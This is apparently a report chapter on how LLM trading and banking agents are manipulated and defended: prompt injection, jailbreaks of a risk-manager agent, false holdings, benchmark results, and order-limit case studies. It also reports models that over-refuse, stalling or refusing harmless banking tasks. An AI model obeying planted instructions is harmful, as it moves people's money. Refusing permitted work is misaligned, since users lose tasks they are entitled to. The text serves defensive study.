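Yan and colleagues tested an adaptive agent, which chooses which tools to use and when, and a fixed-pipeline agent, which always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and order. Both started with $5,000 and traded about 100 US stocks over one simulated October. The nine measures were total and annualised return, volatility, the largest fall from a peak, the share of capital invested, two ratios of return to risk, and the average and maximum share of the portfolio in a single stock. The table gives total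 return for the month.

| What the attacker corrupted | Adaptive agent, clean → attacked | Fixed pipeline, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| News and social media | 11.6% → 5.3% | not reported → 5.8% |
| The agent's instructions | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| The saved record of past trades | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| The holdings reported to the agent | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

The last row shows by far the largest loss. The attacker changed the software the agent uses to check its holdings, so that the agent always appeared to own a certain stock. The fixed-pipeline agent kept trying to sell that stock. Since it didn't own any and the simulation allowed short selling, each sale increased its bet against a rising market. Its positions averaged more than six times its capital, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,929.

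The adaptive agent received the opposite false report, that it owned none of the stock, and kept buying. The price happened to rise, so the agent made money and its return improved. Anyone monitoring only returns would have mistaken the attack for good performance. But the agent's chance of a large loss also rose, because it held up to 63% of its portfolio in one stock instead of 39%.

Of the attacks on the adaptive agent, false instructions did the most harm. The agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had nearly all its money in a single stock. Yan and colleagues call this prompt injection, but they edited the agent's own instructions, which an outsider can't normally reach. Outsiders can't normally reach the agent's records either. The attacks on news needed less access in principle but did less damage.

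Yan and colleagues also simulated a compromised data server, connected through the same open protocol that Robinhood uses. The server reported that Microsoft and Apple had lost about 60% of their value, and the adaptive agent bought both. When the false prices recovered the next day, it sold everything. A day later it made no trades because it still counted the Apple shares among its holdings. Nobody had tampered with the record of those holdings, so the error is a good reason to have ordinary software compare an agent's stated holdings with the broker's records.

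### Agents that supervise other agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a system in which an analyst agent reads the news, a researcher agent argues about what it means, a trader proposes an order, and a risk manager reviews it. In simulations with six large technology stocks, attacks fed the analyst false data and hidden instructions, made the researcher agent argue for the attacker's view, changed the trader's objective, and jailbroke the risk manager. All four roles proved vulnerable, and manipulation spread down the pipeline, so the risk manager can't have stopped every error from earlier stages.

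Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, used the same four roles and kinds of attack and measured how often the attacks succeeded. They simulated trading in Bitcoin and four technology stocks in the first quarter of 2026. They counted an attack as successful if it produced the decision the attacker wanted on a day when the system would otherwise have decided differently.

With the risk manager intact, false news articles succeeded on about 20% of those days and instructions hidden in social media posts on 24% to 30%. A compromised researcher succeeded on 42% to 53%, and a trader with a changed objective on 14% to 18%. The risk manager may have blocked many of the attacks that failed, especially those using the trader, since it was the only agent left to object. But Na and colleagues didn't run the pipeline without it, so the number it blocked is unknown.

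Jailbreak attacks on the risk manager itself succeeded on 96% to 99% of days. This agent also made the final decision, so nothing checked its output. The attacker in this test could tamper with the input to an agent inside the firm's system, which is much more access than someone posting on Reddit has. Still, the result is a strong argument against letting one model both enforce the limits and place the order.

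Using several agents helps somewhat. Attacks that tried to trigger a purchase succeeded on 70% of days against a single agent based on GPT-4.1 and on 29% to 48% of days against the four multi-agent designs. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, which simulated one month of trading in Apple shares. When 15% of the social media posts that the system read were false and negative, a single agent lost 5.2 points of return and a team of agents lost 0.6. At 75%, the single agent lost 5.4 points and the team lost 4.4, so most of the team's advantage had disappeared.

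An attacker can sway a majority vote among three analysts by corrupting only one of them. In Na and colleagues' tests of this arrangement with GPT-4.1, false news forced a purchase on 44% of days and a sale on under 1%. Often one of the honest analysts already wanted to buy, so the corrupted analyst's vote made a majority.

It isn't clear which arrangement of agents best resists attacks. Wang and Saxena had three analysts report to one trader, and attacks succeeded in 9% of runs, compared with 74% when the agents debated as equals. Na and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which one agent combined the analysts' reports. On GPT-4.1, it was usually the most vulnerable of their four arrangements to attacks that tried to force a sale. The two teams used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so a firm would have to test its own system. In both studies, the supervising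 agent got its information from the analysts' reports, so it could detect contradictions between them but couldn't independently check whether a chief executive had really been arrested.

### What the backtests leave out

A backtest replays historical prices and calculates what a strategy would have earned. Rizvani and colleagues included a commission of half a cent per share and an allowance for slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get. Yan and colleagues left out both, as did Na and colleagues. Including fees would have made some attacks look more damaging, since an agent that trades eight times as often pays eight times as many fees.

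Position limits matter more for the largest loss. Rizvani and colleagues' system invested a fixed share of its capital in each position, which limited the damage from any one decision. The agent that lost 61% in *TradeTrap* had no effective limit, and a real broker would almost certainly have refused to let a $5,000 account build a position that large. The 61% loss shows how false records can affect an agent's decisions, but it is a poor estimate of what a customer would lose.

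The headline study is weakest in its treatment of competing news. Its attacker altered every headline about the chosen stock that day, whereas a dishonest editor controls only one publication. If the attacker had altered only one of the nine Nvidia headlines, the seven-day sentiment would have fallen by about 0.02 instead of 0.2, which would rarely be enough to change a position. But nine headlines in a day was unusual. The whole test contained about 6,000 headlines, fewer than two per stock per day, so on a quiet day one altered headline might have been the only one about that stock. A firm that receives more headlines per stock would be harder to fool this way.

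Wang and Saxena tested competition by surrounding one false report with up to 240 other headlines, and the false report still succeeded every time. But the other headlines were general market commentary that didn't contradict it. A real company would deny that the police had arrested its chief executive, probably within hours, so a system that waits for the next morning's opening would also have the denial. It is unclear whether an agent would then give the denial more weight than the false report. Real traders would also react to a visible false report and move the price, an effect that historical prices don't include.

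*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) reviews 15 trading systems from academic research. Wang and Saxena, drawing on that review, say that none of the systems both verifies where a news item came from and compares it with other outlets' coverage.

### Who would profit

Making a trading agent behave badly is easier than profiting from it. The attacker Rizvani and colleagues describe wants only to reduce the owner's profit, which might satisfy a competitor. To make money from the attack, the attacker would need the victim's trades to move the market, and a $1 million fund can't noticeably move Apple's share price.

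These attacks don't always lose the victim money. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a single false report left the average account slightly better off, by $30 when it prompted a purchase and $125 when it prompted a sale. A two-month campaign of false good news raised the value of a $10,000 account by an average of $1,309, because the market happened to rise, while a campaign of false bad news lowered it by $309. Na and colleagues found that the typical successful attack made no difference to the portfolio. Their system couldn't sell short, so a false signal to sell a stock it didn't own had no effect.

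An attacker could profit if many agents read the same post. Each of Wang and Saxena's agents placed an order of about $16,000, and an attacker who expected these orders could buy first and sell to the agents at a higher price. Wang and Saxena estimate a gain of about $10 per agent, or $10,000 for a thousand agents. The estimate is rough and is for a thinly traded stock. The attacker would also need capital and a brokerage account, which would leave a record of the trades. This is ordinary market manipulation aimed at trading agents, and someone willing to take that risk would probably try to deceive human investors at the same time.

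None of these studies reports a confirmed case in which someone manipulated a language model's trades at a regulated firm. The real losses that Na and colleagues cite came from agents with cryptocurrency wallets. In March 2025, someone allegedly entered fraudulent prompts into the dashboard of an agent called AIXBT, which then sent out 55.5 ether. Another agent, belonging to an OpenAI employee, sent $442,000, apparently by accident, to a stranger who had begged for money. Both were unwanted transfers, like the one from Grok's wallet, and neither involved false market news.

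A trading firm might not notice an attack of the kind Rizvani and colleagues describe. Their system stayed profitable even in its worst simulation, and a real firm would have no attack-free run to compare its results with. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store each headline's original code, source and retrieval time so that investigators can search for hidden text afterwards.

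## Order limits, kill switches and warning screens in trading

A trading model's decision has no effect until software turns it into an order and sends it to an exchange. The order must first pass a series of checks, most of them older than language models. Regulators designed these checks to catch typing errors, faulty programs and reckless traders, but a cap on order size works the same way whoever or whatever proposed the order.

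### From the broker to the exchange

In the United States, the main duties come from the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), and traders usually call it Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The EU's closest equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. It goes into more detail about what a firm's software must do before an order leaves the building:

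- A price collar blocks an order whose price is too far from a reference, usually a recent market price.
- A maximum order value and a maximum order volume block a single order that is unusually large in money or in number of shares.
- A message limit stops the firm from sending, changing or cancelling orders too often.
- An execution throttle disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
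- Credit and position limits add up what a customer or the firm has already committed, and block an order that would take the total too high.

Running totals matter when each order looks harmless by itself. RTS 6 therefore requires a firm to count an order towards its limits as soon as the firm sends it. The US rule requires brokers to set thresholds for each customer and for the broker as a whole, and to reject orders that look like duplicates.

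The US rule also requires the broker to keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". This is a form of privilege separation, because a customer's agent can propose orders but has no authority to raise the limits. Under RTS 6, a firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must check the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

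If bad orders get through, the firm needs a kill switch. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every exchange they use. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades. Cancelling old orders doesn't necessarily stop a program from sending new ones, so firms must also be able to shut down the algorithm itself without disrupting the market. An abrupt stop can also be expensive, for instance if the algorithm has bought shares but hasn't yet sold the futures meant to offset them.

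Someone has to notice a problem before they can use the kill switch. RTS 6 makes the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that doesn't report to the trader responsible for watching for problems. Their monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own controls, including mechanisms for managing volatility and policies for suspending a member's access and cancelling trades. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close generally halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and narrower price bands apply to individual stocks. A halt takes effect regardless of what caused the fall, but only after prices have moved.

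### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US listed shares, had several of these controls on 1 August 2012. It still lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. The function lost its safeguard when programmers rearranged the code around it, as happened with Bankr's block on Grok.

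In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server began sending small orders to the market and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled.

The router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

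Knight needed a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and a limit on the whole firm's exposure that would automatically block further orders. A maximum order size would not have helped, since the average trade was for about 100 shares. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million position limit, but no software enforced it. An exposure limit also has to add short sales to purchases instead of subtracting them, because the difference between Knight's long and short positions was only $350 million.

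Knight's price collar didn't apply to these orders because the firm had received them before the market opened. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent 97 emails that identified the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

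Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was trading. One attempt was to remove the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there as well. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router kept running, so a written instruction to disconnect it before investigating would have saved Knight a great deal of money.

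Knight had also missed an earlier warning that is more relevant to altered data. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when trading resumed on Monday. Knight fixed that system but still had no general way to check whether its systems were using stale data. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under the market access rule.

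### Citigroup's basket, May 2022

No one at Knight approved the unwanted orders, but a trader at Citigroup's London broker clicked through two warning windows. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the firm and described the incident almost minute by minute in its *Final Notice* (2024).

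The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of share index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks. Various controls then reduced it.

| Stage | Orders remaining | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| After hard blocks in the order-entry system | 291 | $196 billion |
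| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Not suspended by the algorithm's controls | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

A hard block is a fixed limit that the trader cannot override, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket. The algorithm also spread its sales over the day, so the trader had time to notice the mistake and cancel the order after 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

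Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the entire London order. London had a hard block of $2 billion on each stock, but this was 34 times what the trader meant to sell across all 349 stocks. Citigroup cut the limit per stock to $250 million three days later.

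The warning screens were much less effective than the hard blocks. The order-entry system listed 711 warnings in a single window that showed 18 at a time. Only 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, according to the parallel *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor for banks and large investment firms. The trader dismissed all the others with one click, without scrolling through them. The trader then clicked OK on a second window, which correctly gave the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, some 3,400 times the intended amount.

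The trader had already checked the amount and found what looked like the right number, so this does not seem to have been pure carelessness. A data feed was unavailable that morning, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price. The box for the basket's value therefore showed −58,000,000, which is what a trader selling $58 million of shares would expect to see. The missing data also affected the soft block on the total value, so its warning showed only that the system could not find the figure. After checking the amount, the trader may well have treated the remaining windows as a formality.

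A trader who approves a model's orders could make the same mistake. If a manipulated model also writes the explanation on the approval screen, the explanation will probably support the order. A better screen would calculate the order's value from separate market data, display it prominently, and block the order if that data is missing.

The firm's monitoring also failed to catch the error. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it escalated none of the 284 alerts it received about large orders. A third team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its warning email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Citigroup had also weakened a useful control that suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by 5%. It raised the threshold to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and didn't review it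 for two years. The two authorities fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than the trade had cost.

### What a daily limit caps

The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose an attacker controls a trading model completely, but ordinary software outside the model enforces two fixed limits. The model can trade at most $20 million of shares a day, counted at a reference price, and no trade can take place more than 2% away from that price. Leaving fees aside, the most it can lose through bad execution is:

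$20,000,000 × 0.02 = $400,000 a day

An attacker who trades against the model could collect some of that money, but he can't manipulate the model into overpaying by more than this amount.

The cap covers only the price at which the model trades, not later changes in the value of the shares. If the model buys $20 million of shares every day for five days, it holds $100 million. If their price then falls 10%, it loses $10 million, which is 25 times the most it can lose to bad execution in a day. If the model has sold shares short instead, its potential loss is unlimited, because a share price can keep rising.

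A position limit of $30 million would reduce the loss from the same 10% fall to $3 million. The firm could add a loss limit that shuts the strategy down after it loses a certain amount. Knight had such automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for its router. A loss limit takes effect only after the price has moved, and the firm may lose more while it sells its holdings.

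The calculation also assumes the reference price is correct. If the price collar uses the same corrupted data feed as the model, it will measure the 2% from a false price. The collar should get its price from a separate source and block trading when that source is unavailable.

### Orders that pass every check

A manipulated model can cause losses without placing an enormous order, by buying when it should sell, trading too often, or putting too much money into one stock. The system in the headline experiments invested the same share of its capital in a position whether or not someone had altered the news, so a cap on order size would not have blocked the manipulated trades.

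Firms also set their highest limits well above normal trading, because they need room for genuine large orders. After the 2022 incident, Citigroup gave its London desk a $4 billion basket limit, the same as New York's and about 70 times what the trader had wanted to sell. That limit would stop another $444 billion basket, but a manipulated model could still do a lot of damage with a $3 billion one.

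Limits on individual strategies can be much tighter. Before a firm starts using an algorithm, RTS 6 requires it to set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. If a news-reading model normally trades ten stocks in modest amounts, the firm can set the limits only slightly above that. But tight limits will also block some profitable trades on days with important genuine news.

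RTS 6 provides a good remedy for false records by requiring firms to compare their own trading logs with those of their brokers and exchanges, in real time where those records are available in real time. This comparison would have exposed the false holdings behind the 61% loss in the *TradeTrap* simulation. It does not help against false news, because the broker's records will correctly show the shares that the model bought in response to that news.

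Surveillance has a similar gap. RTS 6 requires an automated system that checks for market manipulation by the firm or its clients and reports its findings by the next trading day. But if a firm buys shares because someone lied to its model, its trades may look just like those of an investor who has changed their view of the company.

The US market access rule is mainly meant to limit the broker's exposure and keep erroneous orders out of the market. It does little to protect customers from their own bad trades. A customer whose agent loses the $5,000 in his account has not exceeded any credit limit. For a retail customer using an agent, the amount in the account and the caps he sets himself are probably better protection than the rule.

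### How supervisors treat AI in trading

RTS 6 doesn't explicitly mention AI, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out in its commentary *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. The US market access rule doesn't either. In 2025 and 2026, supervisors mostly explained how existing duties apply to AI.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published in February 2026, treats trading as algorithmic whenever a program determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. This applies even if a trader has to authorise each order before it goes out. Otherwise, a firm could have an employee click OK on everything a model proposed and claim that a human was trading, though the Citigroup case shows that such a click may do little to stop a bad order.

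A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading, provided that no algorithm executes the trade. The rules may therefore not cover a language model that summarises news for a trader, although a false headline could still mislead the trader through the summary.

ESMA also advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace a supplier or data feed. It warns that small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. This is difficult for a firm that rents its language model, because the supplier may update the model on its own schedule. The firm remains fully responsible under the briefing for any third-party algorithm it uses.

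The briefing is not binding, but Macfarlanes says it creates an expectation that firms will consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. On publication, ESMA (2026) said it might update the briefing as technology develops.

The stress tests in RTS 6 are a poor measure of how well a model resists manipulation. A firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. A system could pass even if its model traded on every false headline, as long as it processed the orders quickly enough. RTS 6 also requires firms to simulate cyber-attacks once a year. A firm could include planted news in that exercise, but RTS 6 doesn't require it.

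ESMA's briefing also drew on a 2024 review of order limits across the EU. ESMA describes the review as a response to the "2022 flash crash in the Nordics", almost certainly the Citigroup incident. Most firms had built the limits into their trading, but their practices often differed and were not always robust.

In the US, FINRA (2025) discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual oversight report, published in December 2025. The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA also reminded brokers that their existing duties apply when they use generative AI. One of FINRA's concerns was that agents might unintentionally use or disclose sensitive information. According to Deschamps Marquis's *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*, FINRA encouraged firms to develop supervision specifically for agents.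 This advice is sensible but much less concrete than a rule requiring brokers to block orders above a certain size.

### When many firms act on the same report

Each firm's limits apply only to its own trading. Suppose 700 firms each sell $2 million of European shares because their models treated the same false report as true. Together they would sell $1.4 billion, as much as Citigroup did, but no firm would have placed an unusual order. A kill switch wouldn't help much either, since each firm would see only its own small trade and a falling market.

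Citigroup caused a market fall but had trouble recognising its own part in it. While the basket was being sold, the team responsible for monitoring it phoned the firm's trading desks and read the newswires to find out why prices were dropping. A firm that did one seven-hundredth of the selling would have almost no chance of working out the cause from its own records.

In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, and the SEC found that some other investors got worse prices as a result. A trading model that uses both prices and news might treat such a price move as confirmation of the false report.

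Supervisors have some evidence that firms depend on the same suppliers. When the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms in 2024, about a third of the reported AI applications came from outside companies. Three suppliers accounted for 44% of the named model providers. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, which would make the crisis worse.

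The survey covered uses ranging from fraud detection to customer service, so it doesn't show how many trading desks share a model. The committee was describing a risk rather than an event. Firms would probably also behave less uniformly than in the example of 700 firms, because those that use the same model give it different instructions, combine its output with different price forecasts and trade at different times. Some traders will also buy from the firms that are selling. Retail agents may behave more alike, because many customers use a broker's ready-made agent and the models come from very few companies.

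An exchange can respond to combined selling better than any single firm can, because it receives orders from all its members. But it halts trading only after a large or sudden move. The false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 moved the S&P 500 by about 1%, far below the 7% fall that now halts trading across the US market. A halt gives people time to check the news and companies time to deny it.

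Finding the cause afterwards would also be difficult. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order, but not the language model or news feed that the algorithm relied on. A supervisor would probably have to ask each firm individually to find out how many had sold because of one false report.

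## Keeping untrusted text away from a banking agent's tools

A cap on transaction size is much less useful against payment fraud than against runaway trading, because a thief can send an invoice for the same amount as a genuine one. A firm whose agent pays bills therefore also needs to protect the agent from manipulation. It can train the model to ignore strangers' instructions, or build the agent so that a stranger's text never reaches the part that makes payments. Researchers have tested both approaches in simulated banks.

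### FinVault

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tests agents in 31 simulated financial scenarios. In each one, an agent handles a task such as reviewing a loan, a merchant's application or an international transfer, and its tool calls change records in a database. The scenarios draw on real regulatory cases and cover credit, insurance, securities, payments, money-laundering checks and risk management.

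The researchers put three to five weaknesses in every FinVault scenario, 107 in total. About 35% would let the agent break a compliance rule, and 28% would let it approve something it shouldn't. The rest involve exceeding someone's permissions, leaking data or hiding an action from auditors. Because the weaknesses are deliberate, FinVault measures how easily someone can talk a model into using them, but not how many a real bank would have.

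FinVault tests each weakness with eight attack techniques, for a total of 856 attacks, and includes 107 legitimate requests. The researchers classify two techniques as prompt injection and four as jailbreaks, including role play and gradual persuasion over several messages. The other two, pretending to have authority and appealing to emotion, also work on human clerks. All eight arrive as messages from the agent's user, so FinVault doesn't test instructions hidden in documents.

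Software checks whether an attack succeeded by comparing the agent's tool calls, the changes to the records and the conversation against conditions specific to the weakness being tested. An agent that says it will approve a fraudulent loan fails the test only if it then approves the loan.

The researchers tested ten models without extra defences. The table gives the results for seven of them.

| Model | Attack success rate | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
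|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The last column is probably more useful to a bank, because an attacker who fails with one technique can try another. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted slightly more attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at least one technique worked on 28 of its 107 weaknesses, compared with 22 for Sonnet.

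Yang and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low rates partly to their tendency to ask for clarification instead of acting when a request was ambiguous. This caution is useful in banking, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Haiku 4.5 on a different benchmark, but that the model often put off vaguely worded financial tasks. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking questions before they could properly measure its resistance.

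Yang and colleagues conclude that insurance work is the most vulnerable, but it had the highest attack success rate for only three of the ten models, and their list of scenarios puts the automated review of insurance claims under credit. They attribute the vulnerability to the exceptions and judgement that insurance work involves, whereas credit decisions follow numerical thresholds. A clerk with discretion is plausibly easier to persuade than one with a fixed threshold.

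They also tested three detectors, which are separate models that classify a request as an attack or as legitimate. Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 61% of attacks but flagged 30% of legitimate requests. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, flagged 37% of attacks and 44% of legitimate requests, which is worse than guessing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged only 12% of legitimate requests but missed almost four in five attacks. If one request in every 1,000 were an attack, Llama Guard 4 would raise about 300 false alarms for each attack and would still miss about four in ten attacks.

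Written warnings interfere less with legitimate cases. In *FinHarness* (2026), adding a general warning about manipulation to a FinVault agent's instructions lowered the attack success rate, while the share of legitimate cases that the agent approved fell from 41.1% to 38.3%, a difference of three cases out of 107. But the agent wasn't performing very well even without the warning, since it approved fewer than half of the legitimate cases.

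### Customers who argue for a refund

Some attackers are ordinary customers who want money they aren't entitled to. Zhang (2025) studied them in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, using 100 scripts across ten kinds of customer service. Five models played the service agent: GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two language-model judges scored each agent's first reply from 0 to 5, and Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

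Airline support was the easiest target, and DeepSeek was the model most likely to comply. The most reliable technique was to split a forbidden request into parts that each looked harmless. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged the replies, and each scored some of its own. The test also stopped after one reply, but a real customer who wants a refund can keep arguing.

The agents in this study had no tools, so the results show only what a model would agree to, which may differ from what a company would pay. If separate software looks up the booking and calculates the refund, a customer gains little by persuading the model. *FraudBench* (2026), a newer test, is closer to a bank's situation because it gives the agent a customer database, privileged tools and a large set of internal policy documents.

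Keeping outside documents away from the tools would not stop customers who put manipulative text in their own requests. The bank has to limit what each customer may do through the agent, as it would on a website.

### An instruction inside a bill

Someone who sends a firm a bill can attack the firm's agent only by planting instructions in what it reads, which is called indirect injection. *AgentDojo* (2024), an early benchmark for these attacks, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Its banking part has 16 tasks and nine attacker goals. The first task, according to *AgentDojo*'s documentation, is to pay a bill saved in a file. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how software afterwards checks the simulated bank to see, for example,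 whether money moved.

The best recent models resist nearly all of these attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each model, covering banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. Without any added defence, the attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this last result does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune. AgentDojo's creators had described their original attacks as relatively simple, and in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt have broken every leading model tried.

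A model can also resist an attack by failing to do its work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested 20 combinations of banking task and attack, and neither Fable 5 nor Gemini 3 Flash made the attacker's payment. But Gemini completed only 60% of the user's tasks while under attack, and Fable 5 completed none, though it completed all of them without an attack. An attacker who can't steal from a firm could therefore still stop it from paying its bills. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks even without an attack. They suspect that the model associates the AgentDojo benchmark with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in a real bank.

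Weaker models still need defences, and the common ones give mixed results. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports tests of a DeepSeek model on the full banking part with four kinds of attack. With stricter written instructions, 1.9% of the attacks succeeded, or about 11 of 576, and the agent completed 87.7% of its tasks. The same instructions had stopped every attack in the researchers' own, separate test. A filter that restricts the agent to the tools it seems to need stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only a quarter of its tasks.

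*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a screening model that inspected tool results for injections. Four of six attacks led to an unauthorised simulated transfer, with or without the screening model. The researchers acknowledge that six attacks are far too few for a general conclusion. In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers still validate many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real financial conditions.

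### Training a model to resist

Developers can train a model to continue with the user's task when a document contains planted instructions. SecAlign (2025) did this with pairs of answers, one that ignored the planted instruction and one that obeyed it, and trained the model to prefer the first. Meta later used a version of the method to produce a model called Meta-SecAlign.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* that a model trained this way mostly learns to recognise familiar attacks. They had a model attempt tasks containing planted instructions and collected its actions, including its mistakes. A stronger model then explained why the correct action was better and what the mistakes would have led to. They trained the original model to produce the explanation and the correct action.

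Both methods made attacks much less likely to succeed on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 27% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B without defensive training, compared with 1.4% with Meta-SecAlign and 5.6% with the new method. But these are small models that failed most of the 16 tasks even without an attack. The original Llama model and Meta-SecAlign each completed four, and the new model completed seven.

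That test used the same attacks on every model, but a determined thief would keep adjusting his text until something worked. Wang and colleagues simulated this with RL-Hammer, a 2025 method that trains one language model to attack another by rewarding each success. They trained a separate attacker against each defended model, using InjecAgent, an older and simpler benchmark. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign started low, rose as the attacker trained, and ended above 60%. The rate against the new defense stayed below 20%.

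Part of the gap between 1.4% and 60% must come from the change of benchmark, but the rise during the attacker's training is good evidence that adaptation matters. The attacker needed many attempts, which a bank might notice. But if the bank uses a model whose weights anyone can download, the attacker can practise on his own copy. Even 20% is much too high for an agent that pays invoices, because a thief can send invoices to many firms.

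The protection also depended on the model writing out its reasoning before acting, which a company might turn off to save money. Wang and colleagues trained a second model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and attacked it on AgentDojo with and without this reasoning. Turning it off raised the attack success rate in banking from 4.9% to 30.6%.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. This prediction is based on experience with earlier AI systems, and better models could prove it wrong. A bank can't wait to find out, but it can restrict what a deceived model can do.

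### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a form of privilege separation for agents, in which the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) turned the idea into a full design. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), who extended it in *CaMeLoT*, describe three main parts:

- The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program for the task before anyone opens a document.
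- The reader is a language model without tools. It reads untrusted text and returns only what the program asks for, such as an email address or an amount.
- The interpreter is ordinary software. It runs the program, makes the tool calls and records where every value came from and who may see it.

If the program combines two values, the result keeps the origins of both. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the values and their origins to a policy, a short piece of code that allows or refuses the call. For instance, CaMeL's policy for changing a bank password requires the new password to come from the user.

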